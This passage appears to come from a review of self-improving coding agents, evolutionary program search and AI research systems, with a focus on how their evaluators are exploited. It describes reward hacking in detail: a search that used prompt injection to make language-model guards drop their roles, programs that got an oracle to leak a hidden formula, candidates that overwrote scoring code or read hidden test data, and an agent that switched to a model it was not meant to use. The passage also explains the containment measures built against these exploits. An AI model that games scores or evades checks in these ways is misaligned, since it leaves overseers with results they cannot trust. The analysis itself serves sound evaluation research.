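If each version is better at improving the next, progress could speed up. Zhang and colleagues assume that coding benchmarks measure this ability, because self-editing is a coding task. The most direct evidence that self-modification helps is their comparison of the full system with a variant in which the original agent always did the editing. The variant improved at first, but its gains soon tapered off, and the full system ended ahead on both benchmarks.

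In AIDE²'s main run, the hand-built agent did all the rewriting, so the editor never improved. In what they call an ignition test, Srikanth and colleagues then replaced the editor with an inner agent discovered partway through the run. Both editors started from the same inner agent and had three runs of 50 steps each. The average final grades were 0.780 for the discovered agent and 0.782 for the hand-built one. The discovered agent reached that level in about half as many steps, but the runs varied so much that they consider the result inconclusive.

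The two results may be compatible. The Darwin Gödel Machine's first agent had only a command line and a crude editing tool, so it had a lot of room to improve at editing, while AIDE²'s hand-built agent was already strong.

Meta-Harness uses a fixed editor, Claude Code, so it cannot show whether changing the editor would help. Its main ablation varies the information the editor receives. On text classification, the median harness reached 34.6 per cent accuracy when Claude Code had only code and scores, 34.9 per cent with added summaries, and 50.0 per cent with full records of the runs. The best harness reached 56.7 per cent, compared with 43.3 per cent for OpenEvolve's best. Lee and colleagues matched the number of evaluations, but Meta-Harness probably cost more in model calls because its agent reads old records before each proposal.

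### What carries over to new tasks and models

A search can produce a harness that works only on the tasks used to select it, so Zhang et al. and Lee et al. both tested their results on other tasks.

| Rewritten program | New test | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent evolved on SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the model | Original agent, 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Agent evolved on SWE-bench | o3-mini as the model | Original agent, 23.0% | 33.0% |
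| Agent evolved on SWE-bench | Polyglot | Original agent, 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Agent evolved on Polyglot | SWE-bench | Original agent, 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Meta-Harness classifier | Nine new datasets | Best hand-designed harness, 70.2% | 73.1% |

The gains vary widely, but all are positive. Lee and colleagues also searched for a harness that looks up solved examples to help models with olympiad mathematics. It raised accuracy by an average of 4.7 percentage points across five models. The abstract describes all five as held out, although the team had used one of them to select the harness. The other four gained about 5.1 points on average, which still supports the claim that the harness transfers to new models. An ordinary keyword search gained 3.4 points, so most of the benefit came from looking up examples at all.

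The result on TerminalBench-2 does not show whether the new harness transfers to other tasks, because the search and the test used the same 89 command-line tasks. The new harness solved 76.4 per cent of them with Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 74.7 per cent for one of the harnesses the search started from, a difference of one or two tasks.

AIDE²'s final agent matched or beat the hand-built one on four outside benchmarks, including a weather-forecasting problem unlike any of the selection tasks. An earlier version from the same run outperformed the final agent on two of the four, so later rewrites did not improve results on every benchmark.

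Srikanth and colleagues also tested separately for reward hacking. The agents sped up kernels measured in isolation, and the team then checked how much of the speed-up remained when a model used the kernels in training. The reward-hacking rate fell from 55 per cent for the first agent to 32 per cent for the last, compared with 39 per cent for the hand-built agent. With 38 cases, the difference between the last agent and the hand-built one is only three cases, but the drop from the first agent to the last is much larger.

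### Organon

EvoX can change its selection rule, but the procedure that rewrites the rule is fixed. The Darwin Gödel Machine can change its agent but keeps a fixed selection rule. Huawei's Organon can change both the selection rule and the procedure that rewrites it. In *Organon*, Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe this as a path from evolutionary search to recursively self-improving agents.

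A single agent decides how many candidates to generate before it looks at the results. It can then rewrite how the search picks parents, requests edits and chooses which programs to keep. It can also change its memory, its diagnostic tools, the instructions it gives worker agents, and the code that controls its own steps. Each revision leaves the archive intact, and the agent can undo a change that doesn't work.

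In one contest, the agent found that major redesigns succeeded only when they started from short programs, which its archive had been discarding because others scored higher. It changed the archive's rule to keep the best short program. In another, a survival rule was backwards and kept the five weakest programs. The agent noticed and corrected the error, and restored a discarded program that became an ancestor of the eventual winner.

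Ahmed and colleagues compared Organon with OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and EvoX on 21 tasks, with up to 100 candidates each. Organon did best on 17, tied on one and lost on three, including the 26-circle problem. Its average on ten programming contests was 20.5 per cent above EvoX's, although more than half of that lead came from two contests. The margins were tiny on some systems tasks.

The workers could not run code or search the web, so each wrote its program without testing it, as the model does in a fixed loop. This makes the comparison more informative about control of the search than CORAL's comparison, in which agents could test programs locally. But Organon sometimes added its own checks before evaluation, and the main agent's reasoning uses extra compute that a limit on the number of candidates does not account for.

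The paper has no ablation that isolates the effect of the revisions. It reports that on 14 tasks, at least 70 per cent of the improvement came after the first revision. But the first revision typically happened after four of the 100 candidates, so nearly all of the search came after it too. Running the same agent with revisions blocked would be a better test. Ahmed and colleagues leave controlled ablations to future work, along with transferring what the agent develops on one task to the next.

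### More agency or a better-tuned optimiser

Whether these changes add agency depends on who decides to make them and how far they can reach.

| System | When a change happens | What a model can rewrite | What people fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaEvolve | When a formula detects a stall | Advice in later prompts | The formulas and the evaluator |
| EvoX | When a monitor detects a stall | The selection and archive functions | The monitor and the evaluator |
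| Meta-Harness | Every round | Another model's harness | Both models, the tasks and the scoring |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Every round | The agent's own code | The model, the benchmark, and the parent and archive rules |
| AIDE² | Every round | The inner agent, including its search rule | The models, the budgets, the private tests and the rule for keeping the best agent |
| Organon | When the agent chooses | The search, tools, memory, worker instructions and its own control code | The starting program, the official evaluator and the number of candidates |

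AdaEvolve's formulas only tune an optimiser. EvoX lets the model help decide which past attempts to read, what to remember and how to search, but only when the monitor triggers a call to it. The functions the model writes in a single reply then run for many rounds. EvoX still doesn't give the model tools or a working session in which to pursue a plan.

Organon gives its agent more control, because the agent chooses when to revise, what to measure and, within the budget, when to stop. By the earlier count, it makes six of the nine decisions, one more than CORAL's agents. On three tasks, it also sent 38 of 300 candidates to a different model, although the comparison was meant to keep the model the same. That model has lower independent ratings than the usual one, so the switch probably didn't inflate the scores, but it shows that an agent with broad permission to revise itself can change conditions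 that people expected to stay fixed.

Written rules have an advantage over decisions an agent makes as it runs, because people can read them. Lee and colleagues point out that hard-coded answers are visible in a harness's code, while overfitting in a model's weights is not. Reviewing two functions from EvoX is also easier than reading hours of an agent's logs. The advantage shrinks as edits accumulate. Srikanth and colleagues describe the agents AIDE² discovered as complex and hard to interpret, and do not know which parts drive their performance. When they replayed one rule meant to guard against lucky scores, it never changed which program the agent selected.

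All six systems leave the problem and the official evaluator to people. Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark fails to measure properties such as safety, repeated self-modification could amplify the resulting problems. Protecting the evaluator is also harder when the system can edit its own code. In AIDE², the private scoring script for one task had a bug that made it crash on every test case if a single one failed. The final agent included a patch that prevented this. Srikanth and colleagues note that the system repaired the evaluation instead of exploiting it. But the patch, which came from the search, still changed how the private scoring worked and may account for some of the rise in the grade.

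## Who writes the evaluator and how searches exploit it

The final agent from AIDE² worked around a fault in its scoring script, which improved the evaluation. A search can just as easily exploit such a fault. It raises whatever score the evaluator returns, whether FunSearch's formula picks the parents or an agent reads a leaderboard. People rely on that score as a proxy for what they want, such as a valid schedule or a clean signal.

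The safety argument therefore depends mostly on the evaluator. Limits on a model's memory, tools and goals do not affect whether the winning program is any good.

*Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) applies AlphaEvolve to three mathematical problems and leaves people to design harnesses whose scores reflect the intended mathematics. A mistake in a harness is easy to miss because the scores keep rising.

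### Exploits in fixed loops

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, ran AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. The search sometimes found loopholes in the set-up instead of genuine solutions, which they call a "cheating phenomenon". They attribute it to evaluators that check a condition at only some of the points where it must hold, and to cheap language models used inside the evaluation.

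An invented example shows how the spot checks fail. Suppose a function on the interval from 0 to 1 must never be negative, and the evaluator checks it at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on. The function

f(x) = −A sin²(100πx)

is zero at every one of those points, so it passes, but it drops to −A halfway between them. Its average is −A/2. If a lower average earns a better score, the search can improve without limit by making A larger.

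The trouble with cheap models came up in two experiments where the candidate programs could call a language model while they ran. In one, a program had to identify hidden mathematical functions. It gained 1,000 units for each correct answer, lost 1 unit each time it looked up the function's value at a point, and lost 10 units each time it put a simple question to an "oracle", a language model that had been given the function and told not to reveal it. Scoring one program took hundreds of calls to the oracle, so the team could afford only a very cheap model. Eventually, the search produced programs whose questions made the oracle repeat the formula in its answer. From then on, the best programs were those that extracted the formula fastest. The team stopped this by restricting the oracle to "yes" and "no", but it still gave many wrong answers.

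The other experiment was a logic puzzle with three doors, which hid $0, $100 and $110, and three guards with different rules about lying. A program could ask two yes/no questions before it opened a door. The evaluator ran the program on all 36 arrangements of guards and prizes, with cheap language models playing the guards, and scored it by its average prize. Opening a door at random earns $70 on average.

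Within minutes, AlphaEvolve found a logically perfect strategy that should earn $110 every time. It earned $83 because the guards kept misunderstanding questions of the form "would you say yes if I asked you...". Clearer wording raised this to $94. Later programs told the guards to drop their roles and answer truthfully, and the last of them earned the full $110. The evaluator therefore gave a correct solution a lower score than one that bypassed the puzzle.

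The puzzle also suggests that a fixed loop can find exploits by more than luck. The model explicitly proposed attacking the simulation with prompt injection, text that overrides a language model's instructions. It had no tools and no memory between calls, but it thought of the attack within a single reply. In code comments, it also named the guards' model as the main obstacle. AlphaEvolve's prompts include past programs, so comments like these can reach later calls.

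A more public case came in February 2025, when Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used evolutionary search to write faster kernels for NVIDIA processors. Outside users soon found that some of the reported speed-ups were not real. The company acknowledged that the search had found a flaw in the evaluation code that let some kernels avoid the correctness check.

A search can also miss the goal without exploiting anything, if the score covers only part of that goal. On a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, about covering most of an n × n grid with as few rectangles as possible, Georgiev and colleagues prompted AlphaEvolve for a method that works for every n but scored it only where n is a perfect square. AlphaEvolve found the optimum for those sizes. For n = 36, this is 45 rectangles, compared with 70 for an easy construction. The resulting program was erratic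 on other sizes.

### Scoring that errs against the candidate

Every evaluator of this kind has errors, but its designer can often choose whether those errors raise or lower scores. If they can only lower scores, a search cannot improve its score by exploiting them.

Georgiev and colleagues did this for a three-dimensional version of the moving sofa problem, which asks for the largest solid that fits through a corridor with two turns. The candidate program supplies only a path, a sequence of small shifts and rotations. The evaluator then fills the corridor with a solid and removes everything that would leave the corridor at any step, so the program never reports a volume itself. Because standard geometry software accumulated errors over thousands of steps, the team divided the solid into cells and counted only those that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout. This gave a volume of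 at least 1.81, compared with about 1.77 for the better of two earlier designs. They estimate the true volume at 1.84, about 0.03 more than the strict count.

A strict evaluator can also exclude valid solutions. For a problem about points and lines in the plane, the same team allowed only points with whole-number coordinates, because a computer can't reliably tell from rounded numbers whether a point lies exactly on a line. Some arrangements can't be drawn with whole-number coordinates, so the search could not find them.

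A search can also use a fast, approximate score and then apply an exact check to the winner. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) does this for ω, where the work of multiplying two n × n matrices grows roughly as n^ω. AlphaEvolve rewrote a program that takes about five hours on a graphics processor to compute an upper limit on ω. A separate program then rounded the final solution to exact fractions and replaced every logarithm with a conservative fractional estimate, so that rounding errors could not make the limit look lower than it was. ShinkaEvolve's circle packing shows why the exact check is worthwhile, since a tolerant script accepted the packing and AlphaEvolve's exact check would have rejected it.

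### Faults in evaluators that many systems share

Most of the comparisons between fixed loops and agents rely on evaluators that one team wrote and others reused, so a fault in one evaluator can distort the results of several papers. CORAL (Qu et al.) and AgentDiscover (Farahbakhsh et al.) both examined the evaluators for the same 11 tasks. CORAL corrected four of them, and AgentDiscover describes vulnerabilities in five. Three evaluators appear in both papers, with different faults, so together the papers found problems in six of the 11. AgentDiscover states that it did not attempt an exhaustive audit.

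Some of the faults that Qu and colleagues fixed were gaps in the arithmetic of scoring. In transaction scheduling, the evaluator gave a schedule the score

1,000,000 / (1 + total running time)

without first requiring that the schedule be valid. CORAL's average of 4,566 corresponds to a running time of about 218. A schedule that ignored conflicts between transactions and finished in 150 would have scored 6,623 and looked like a huge advance. Such a schedule now scores zero. In a task about placing models on graphics processors, the evaluator skipped any test case on which the program crashed, so a program could raise its average by failing on the hard cases.

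Farahbakhsh and colleagues group what they found into three kinds of fault.

The simplest flaw in an evaluator is incomplete checking of the output. In one task, a program must reorder a table's rows and columns so that a language model can reuse as much previously processed text as possible. The evaluator never checked that the result was a reordering of the original table, so a program that discarded the table and returned the same long line repeatedly scored 0.994, while the best valid program scored 0.737.

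Other evaluators let the candidate control the scoring. A candidate that runs in the same process as the scoring code can replace the scoring functions or print a result that the evaluator accepts as its own. One candidate got a score of 200 million this way on the signal-processing task. The remedy is to run the candidate separately, accept only its proposed solution, and compute the score where the candidate's code has never run.

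The third fault is information leakage, which affected a task about balancing the load of a mixture-of-experts model across processors. The evaluator scores each plan on the next batch of recorded work, which must stay hidden because the task is to predict it. AgentDiscover's sandbox kept the agent away from this data, but the programs the agent submitted could read it when they ran, and a list of forbidden keywords failed to stop them. The feedback also leaked data. The server returned whatever a program printed and replayed the same batches in the same order every time, so programs printed their inputs and later programs contained the answers. In one run this raised the score from 0.153, the best valid result, to 0.201.

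A fixed loop could exploit these faults too, because its programs also run on a machine with files, and OpenEvolve can put a program's error messages into the next prompt. But the printing exploit takes two steps, and selection by score doesn't favor the first, because a program that prints its inputs scores no better than an identical one that doesn't. An agent can submit such a program to get the information and use it afterwards. The load-balancing case is therefore the clearest sign in the audit that an agent can reach exploits that a fixed loop would find only by chance. Farahbakhsh and colleagues don't report whether the printing was deliberate or began as ordinary debugging.

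### The signal-processing task

These faults most visibly changed published results on a task that EvoX also used, in which a program must filter noise from a changing signal. The evaluator did not check the length of the output, so a program could return just two samples. Two samples form a straight line, which is perfectly smooth and correlates almost perfectly with nearly anything. That output scored 0.9259, exactly the score AgentDiscover reached before the correction.

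Farahbakhsh and colleagues corrected the evaluator and ran all five systems again with Claude Opus 4.6.

| System | Original evaluator | Corrected evaluator | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvolve (fixed) | 0.6420 | 0.7286 | +0.0866 |
| ShinkaEvolve (fixed) | 0.8171 | 0.7635 | −0.0536 |
| EvoX (adaptive) | 0.7306 | 0.7288 | −0.0018 |
| CORAL (agent-run) | 0.8229 | 0.7790 | −0.0439 |
| AgentDiscover (agent-run) | 0.9259 | 0.7948 | −0.1311 |

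Both agent-run systems, AgentDiscover and CORAL, lost points in the last column, while OpenEvolve, the plainest loop, gained. AgentDiscover lost the most, but ShinkaEvolve, a fixed loop, lost more than CORAL, so the column is not clearly a measure of cheating.

OpenEvolve's gain is a bigger problem for this reading. Farahbakhsh and colleagues write that the correction leaves the scores of valid solutions unchanged, so a stricter evaluator can't by itself have raised OpenEvolve's score. The gain must come from some other difference in how the two scores were obtained. For example, the original scores of the four older systems are averages over four trials, taken from Qu and colleagues, while each corrected score is that of the best program from a single run. Whatever the cause, OpenEvolve's score rose by 0.087, about twice CORAL's loss, so CORAL's loss could have nothing to do with exploits.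 AgentDiscover's loss is different because the exploit is known.

Even so, one run in which an agent-run system cheated is little evidence of how often such systems cheat. If agents exploit a given flaw in 60 per cent of runs and fixed loops in 20 per cent, the chance that only the agent cheats in one run of each is 0.6 × 0.8 = 48 per cent. If both cheat in 40 per cent of runs, that chance is 0.4 × 0.6 = 24 per cent. The result is only twice as likely under the first assumption as under the second, so it is weak evidence that agents cheat more often. With 20 runs of each, 12 exploits against 4 would be hard to attribute to chance. The experiment is feasible for a task like this one. It would keep the faulty evaluator and give every system the same model and budget, and someone would read the winning programs.

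The corrected scores are also flawed, because the evaluator favours smooth outputs and the true signal oscillates. The exact right answer scores only 0.727, and all five systems score higher. Above 0.727, a higher score can't mean that a program has come closer to the true signal, and at least part of it must come from smoothing too much. Farahbakhsh and colleagues explain this, and they kept the formula so that their scores would stay comparable with earlier work. That is reasonable for a benchmark, but AgentDiscover's corrected lead of 0.016 over CORAL doesn't show which of the two removes noise better.

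### When a model writes or replaces the test

People wrote all of these faulty evaluators, or were at least responsible for them. A model might do better, since tedium wouldn't keep it from writing routine checks, such as one for the length of an output. But people supply the official evaluator in the systems from OpenEvolve to Organon, so experiments with those systems can't show how reliable a model's own test would be under a long search. The experiments do provide a list of ways evaluators fail, which can be used to reason about how each kind of model-made evaluator would perform.

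A model can write the test as an ordinary program. The main danger is that its mistakes in the test will match its mistakes in the solution. If a model takes "filter the signal" to mean "make it smooth", it will probably write a smoothing program and a test that rewards smoothness, so the program will score well despite the mistake. A person who reads the test may notice this. Some easy checks also work no matter who wrote the test. One is to score an answer already known to be right. On the signal-processing task, that answer would have scored 0.727, which would have raised the question of how any answer could score higher. Another is to submit useless answers, such as an empty output or a constant table, and see whether any score well.

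A language model can also grade each candidate directly. The AI Scientist, which writes whole research papers, uses one as its reviewer. AlphaEvolve has such grading as an option, and CORAL's evaluators can return a language model's written critique along with the score. A bad judgment wastes an attempt if it only feeds into the next prompt, but it can do much more harm if it decides which candidates survive.

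When a judge's scores decide which candidates survive, the search tends to select for the judge's errors. Suppose that all candidates are equally good and that the judge's errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. On average, error then adds about 1.5σ to the top score among 10 candidates, 3.2σ among 1,000, and 4.9σ among a million. If the candidates' true quality also varies normally, and the judge's scores have a correlation of r with it, then on average only a share r² of the winner's lead in score over the typical candidate is real. That share is 81 per cent when r = 0.9 and 49 per cent when r = 0.7.

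So a judge that agrees well with people on a random sample of programs may still be a poor evaluator for a search. It needs to agree with them on the highest-scoring programs, so people should grade those by hand. The calculation is also optimistic because it treats errors as random. The guards in the logic puzzle made errors that the right wording could trigger every time, and the search found that wording.

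The most ambitious possibility is an evaluator that changes along with the solutions. Qu and colleagues leave this to future work. They note that evaluators for many important problems are hard to obtain, incomplete or ambiguous, and they mention three approaches: refining the evaluator step by step, training a model as a critic, and having people and agents negotiate what counts as progress.

People already do something like this by hand. Georgiev and colleagues saw their oracle leak and restricted it to two words, and Farahbakhsh and colleagues saw AgentDiscover's two-sample trick and added a check. In both cases the search tested the evaluator well, probably better than a person reading the code would have. A model could propose such repairs too, and would be faster. This fails if the model that makes the repairs also gains from higher scores, because loosening a test is usually easier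 than improving a solution. Scores from before and after a change are also not comparable unless someone runs the old programs through the new evaluator. The negotiation that Qu and colleagues mention would at least require a person to agree to each change.

### Proof checkers

Mathematics has a kind of evaluator that is far harder to fool. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a person states a theorem in a formal language, and the software accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) sets this beside the usual form of program search. AlphaEvolve looks for the program p with the highest value of a score V(p), whereas a prover looks for any proof π of the theorem T with

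Verifier(π, T) = 1

A proof checker gives no partial credit and accepts no approximations, so it rejects every bad proof, however many the search produces.

Georgiev and colleagues took one result all the way through such a process. They were looking for small Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction, in a space whose coordinates are whole numbers modulo a prime p. AlphaEvolve found a construction in three dimensions that works for every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, and needs at most

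p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

points. For p = 5 this is 53 of the 125 points in the space. Deep Think, another Google system, derived a formula for the size and wrote a proof in ordinary mathematical language, and the team compared the formula with the sizes they had computed for several primes. AlphaProof then turned one such proof into Lean.

The proof in four dimensions involved elliptic curves, which AlphaProof could not handle. There was also no exact formula to compare with the computed sizes, so the mathematicians had to check the argument themselves. Formal checking was possible only where the proof was fairly elementary and Lean's library already contained everything it needed.

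Even with a perfect proof checker, people still have to write the theorem statement correctly. The checker confirms only that a proof establishes the theorem as written, so a valid proof of a misstated theorem will pass. This error is the formal counterpart of the table task's failure to require a reordering. There is much less to check, though, and a person can read a one-page statement more reliably than a scoring program and all the code it calls. Most goals of program search, such as faster kernels or cleaner data, have no such statement to prove. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* makes the same point about verifiers in general, noting that the approach covers only the parts of science that have them.

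### From the structure of the loop to containment

In a fixed loop, the model can't read the evaluator because it has no tools for opening files. A coding agent has those tools, so someone has to block its access to the evaluator.

CORAL copies the scoring code to a private folder that its agents can't open. Agents submit through a command, and a separate process runs the scoring code for up to five minutes by default. The agents have no internet access unless the user turns it on. Qu and colleagues claim only that these measures reduce the opportunities for reward hacking.

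AgentDiscover's barriers are more elaborate. The agent's container never holds the evaluator or the database password. When an agent submits a program, the server copies it into a second container with no network connection and scores it there. The server also fetches any hidden test data before the first candidate exists. After the load-balancing exploits, Farahbakhsh and colleagues stopped returning programs' printed output and began replacing the private data with an empty folder while a candidate runs.

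Some of this depends on the agent's compliance. The search agent's container needs a network connection so the agent can reach its language model. AgentDiscover removes the agent's web tools by default and instructs it not to look up results by any other means, but the agent could disobey. And one of the four supported container systems can't cut the second container's connection. Agents have a reason to look for outside information, because it can help a lot. On a packing problem, four CORAL agents scored 84.2 without web search and 89.4 with it, and the earlier record was 87.

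Hiding the evaluator also prevents an agent from testing programs against it before submission, which is one of the main advantages an agent has. In CORAL's runs, agents locally tested 61 per cent of their transaction schedules but none of their programs for placing models on processors, a task whose evaluator generates random tests.

Containment addresses two of the three faults in the audit. It can prevent a candidate from interfering with the scoring or seeing hidden data. It does not fix incomplete checks. The two-sample output would still have scored 0.9259 under containment, because both the program and its output were permitted. Hiding the evaluator doesn't help either if it accepts what the candidate reports without checking it. The CORAL paper includes a minimal example of a scoring program for people who want to add their own tasks. The example runs the agent's program and uses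 whatever number it prints as the score. CORAL's evaluator for one of the mathematical tasks recomputes the result itself, but if a user copied the example unchanged, a candidate could get any score by printing it.

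## Systems that choose the question and run the experiments

People supply the problem and the official evaluator for every system discussed so far, from FunSearch to Organon. Research agents propose questions, design experiments and judge their own results, so they partly take over the first two of the nine decisions. Drexler's argument implies that people will keep exactly those two.

Four systems have enough published detail to examine. The AI Scientist works on machine learning, Co-Scientist and Robin have mainly worked on biomedicine, and Kosmos analyses datasets from many fields. All four start from something a person provides, such as a theme, a disease or a dataset.

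### From a code template to a tree search

Sakana AI and its university partners built The AI Scientist to take machine-learning research from idea to finished paper. "We're saying the AI gets to be the scientist," Jeff Clune, one of its developers, told Scientific American. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions of the system.

The first version starts from a human-written code template that reproduces a standard training run, such as training a small language model on the works of Shakespeare. The model proposes variations on the template and rates each idea from 1 to 10 for interestingness, novelty and feasibility. The harness checks the ideas against a database of papers and discards those too close to published work. The system then plans up to five experiments and runs them in order, making up to four attempts to repair each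 one that crashes.

The template fixed the starting algorithm and the benchmark, so whoever wrote it had already settled much of the question. Each new topic also needed a new template. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) add in *The AI Scientist-v2* that running the experiments in a fixed order often made them short-sighted.

The second version has no template. The model writes a proposal that resembles the abstract of a paper, and later writes all the code itself. The experiments go through four stages: a minimal working version, tuning, the main experiments, and ablations, which remove one component at a time to see what it contributed. Each stage is a tree search in which every node is one experiment:

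1. The model writes a plan and a program, and the harness runs the program immediately, for at most an hour.
2. If the program crashes, the harness marks the node as buggy and keeps the error message.
3. If it works, the system plots the results, and a model that can read images criticises the charts. A misleading chart also makes the node buggy.
4. The harness picks nodes to extend. With a preset probability it picks a buggy one to repair. Otherwise a language model chooses the most promising working node, based on its scores, how training went and the quality of its charts.
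5. At the end of the stage, a model picks the best node as the starting point for the next stage.

FunSearch could use a formula for the choice in step 4 because every candidate's score measured the same thing. An experiment in an open-ended project may return several numbers, none of which measures whether the idea is worth pursuing. The AI Scientist therefore uses a model's opinion where the fixed loop used a measurement. People still set the order of the stages, the time limits and the instructions for each judge.

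### Three submissions to a workshop

The developers tested the second version by submitting papers to a workshop at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. The workshop covered negative and unexpected results in deep learning, and its organisers had agreed to the experiment.

People made several choices before any paper reached the reviewers. According to Yamada and colleagues, the system generated about 20 ideas from the workshop's theme. The team then changed the prompt to ask for real-world applications, such as agriculture or public health, and got about 20 more. They picked three of the roughly 40 ideas, ran the whole process several times for each, read the manuscripts and submitted the best one for each idea. Nobody edited the ideas, the code or the text.

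The reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions might be AI-generated, but not which ones. They gave one of the three papers scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10. This put it in roughly the top 45 per cent and above the average acceptance threshold, which the other two papers did not reach. The team withdrew the paper, as agreed beforehand, but the organisers said they would very probably have accepted it otherwise.

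Lu and colleagues point out that without human filtering the system would have produced the same papers, plus others, at greater cost. That is a fair defence of the claim that a machine wrote the accepted paper, but it isn't evidence of how good the system's papers usually are. Yamada and colleagues say they only wanted to know whether the system could get at least one paper accepted.

The workshop accepted 70 per cent of submissions. At that rate, three ordinary submissions would yield about two acceptances on average, and at least one 97 per cent of the time (1 − 0.3³ = 0.973). One of The AI Scientist's three papers was accepted, and people had picked those three as the best of a larger pool. Three papers are too few to estimate an acceptance rate, but the result gives no evidence that the system matched the typical human entrant.

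The accepted paper tested whether penalising abrupt changes in a network's internal representations during training would help it handle new combinations of familiar parts. The penalty didn't help. When Yamada and colleagues inspected the code, they found that about 57 per cent of the data overlapped between the training and test sets, which could seriously undermine the results. One of the paper's charts also contradicted its text. The reviewers' main criticisms, which did not include the overlap, were weak motivation, the use of a single type of network and artificial data. The team judged none of the three papers good enough for the main conference.

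### A reviewer that accepts too much

The AI Scientist also includes an Automated Reviewer. A language model, o4-mini, writes five reviews of a paper following the guidelines of NeurIPS, another leading conference, and then combines them into a decision. Lu and colleagues compared these decisions with ICLR's real ones using balanced accuracy, the average of the share of accepted papers that the reviewer also accepted and the share of rejected papers that it also rejected.

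The reviewer scored 69 per cent on papers up to 2024 and 66 per cent on papers from 2025, which the model could not have seen in training. Human reviewers scored 66 per cent in a 2021 experiment in which two NeurIPS committees judged the same papers. Lu and colleagues conclude that the Automated Reviewer performs about as well as people do. The two groups make opposite mistakes, however:

| Reviewer | Accepted papers it would reject | Rejected papers it would accept |
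|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers (2021) | 52% | 17% |
| Automated Reviewer (2025 papers) | 17% | 52% |

Balanced accuracy gives the two error rates equal weight, but passing weak papers is the more serious problem in a search that produces many weak papers and few good ones. Suppose that 10 out of 100 generated papers are good. At the rates in the table, the Automated Reviewer would pass about 8 good papers and 47 weak ones, so about 15 per cent of the papers it passed would be good. The human reviewers would pass about 5 good papers and 15 weak ones, so about 24 per cent would be good. Losing half of the good papers matters, but a system that generates papers cheaply can write more.

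Lu and colleagues also use the Automated Reviewer to show that The AI Scientist's papers improve with newer models and with larger tree searches. The trend may well be real, but the reviewer is so lenient that its scores are little help in judging how close the papers come to the standard of a good conference.

### Co-Scientist's tournament of hypotheses

Google's Co-Scientist proposes hypotheses and leaves the experiments to people. A scientist describes a research goal in ordinary language, with any constraints, and can attach papers. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, built it from several agents that all use the same model, Gemini 2.0, with different instructions. Together they form an evolutionary search in which the candidates are hypotheses and the evaluator is a language model:

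- The Generation agent reads the literature, stages debates between imaginary experts and writes the first hypotheses.
- The Reflection agent reviews them as a peer reviewer would, and can search the web to check them.
- The Ranking agent compares hypotheses in a tournament.
- The Evolution agent combines, simplifies or deliberately departs from the top-ranked hypotheses.
- The Proximity agent groups similar hypotheses, which helps to remove duplicates and arrange matches.
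- The Meta-review agent summarises recurring criticisms, and the harness adds its summary to the other agents' prompts.

The Evolution agent enters each revised hypothesis in the tournament as a separate competitor and keeps the original, so a bad revision can't replace a good hypothesis. *HypoEvolve* (2026), which applies a genetic algorithm to scientific hypotheses, names Co-Scientist as its closest multi-agent reference point.

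The tournament uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. Every hypothesis starts at 1,200. In the standard form of the system, a competitor rated R_A has an expected score against one rated R_B of

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

and after the match its rating changes by K(S_A − E_A), where S_A is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets the size of the steps. A hypothesis rated 1,400 should beat one rated 1,200 about 76 per cent of the time. If it wins, it gains only 0.24K, but if it loses, it drops by 0.76K. For top-ranked hypotheses, a match is a debate that the model stages before it picks the winner. Lower-ranked ones get a single quick comparison, to save computing.

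Across 203 research goals, the hypotheses that Co-Scientist produced later in a run had higher Elo ratings than the earlier ones. Gottweis and colleagues take this as a sign of self-improvement, but caution that the ratings do not rest on independent ground truth. An Elo rating only reflects how a hypothesis did against its rivals in the judge's opinion, whereas a kernel that runs in 1,100 cycles does so regardless of what else is in the archive. Ratings would rise in the same way if the later hypotheses were only more persuasive to Gemini.

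The results against other standards are less impressive than the ratings. Experts ranked the outputs of four AI systems on 11 research goals without knowing which system had written what. Co-Scientist came first, but its average rank of 2.36, where 1 is best, was only slightly better than the roughly 2.5 expected from random ranking.

The Reflection agent's ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones was also limited. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, its area under the curve was 0.651 with web search. This means it would rate a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one about 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. It was much better at spotting old ideas, which a web search can help with, though a search usually can't help check whether a new hypothesis is true. The agent gave published ideas an average novelty score of 6.14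 out of 10 without web search and 2.38 with it.

### What people tested in the laboratory

Because the judge is this uncertain, the case for Co-Scientist depends on experiments. People chose which hypotheses to test and ran the experiments, most of which concerned acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer.

| Hypotheses | How people chose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Existing drugs for leukaemia | Oncologists picked 5 from the 30 top-ranked | 3 of 5 inhibited leukaemia cells |
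| Drugs with no earlier evidence in leukaemia | Experts reviewed the list and picked the top 3 | 1 of 3 inhibited leukaemia cells |
| Drug combinations for leukaemia | The team tested 7 that the system proposed | 5 reinforced each other in one cell line, 3 in another, 2 in both |
| Targets for treating liver scarring | Experts picked 3 top-ranked targets | Drugs against 2 of 3 reduced scarring in miniature lab-grown livers |

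KIRA6 was the only success among the drugs without earlier evidence. Gottweis and colleagues emphasise that it took only 10 nanomoles per litre to halve the viability of one type of leukaemia cell, compared with 180 for non-leukaemia control cells. But in two of the other three leukaemia lines the figures were 870 and 1,750, so KIRA6 was weaker against those cancers than against the cells that a treatment should spare. The result is a lead for one subtype of the disease, and the researchers suggest that the drug may work best on more primitive, stem-like leukaemias.

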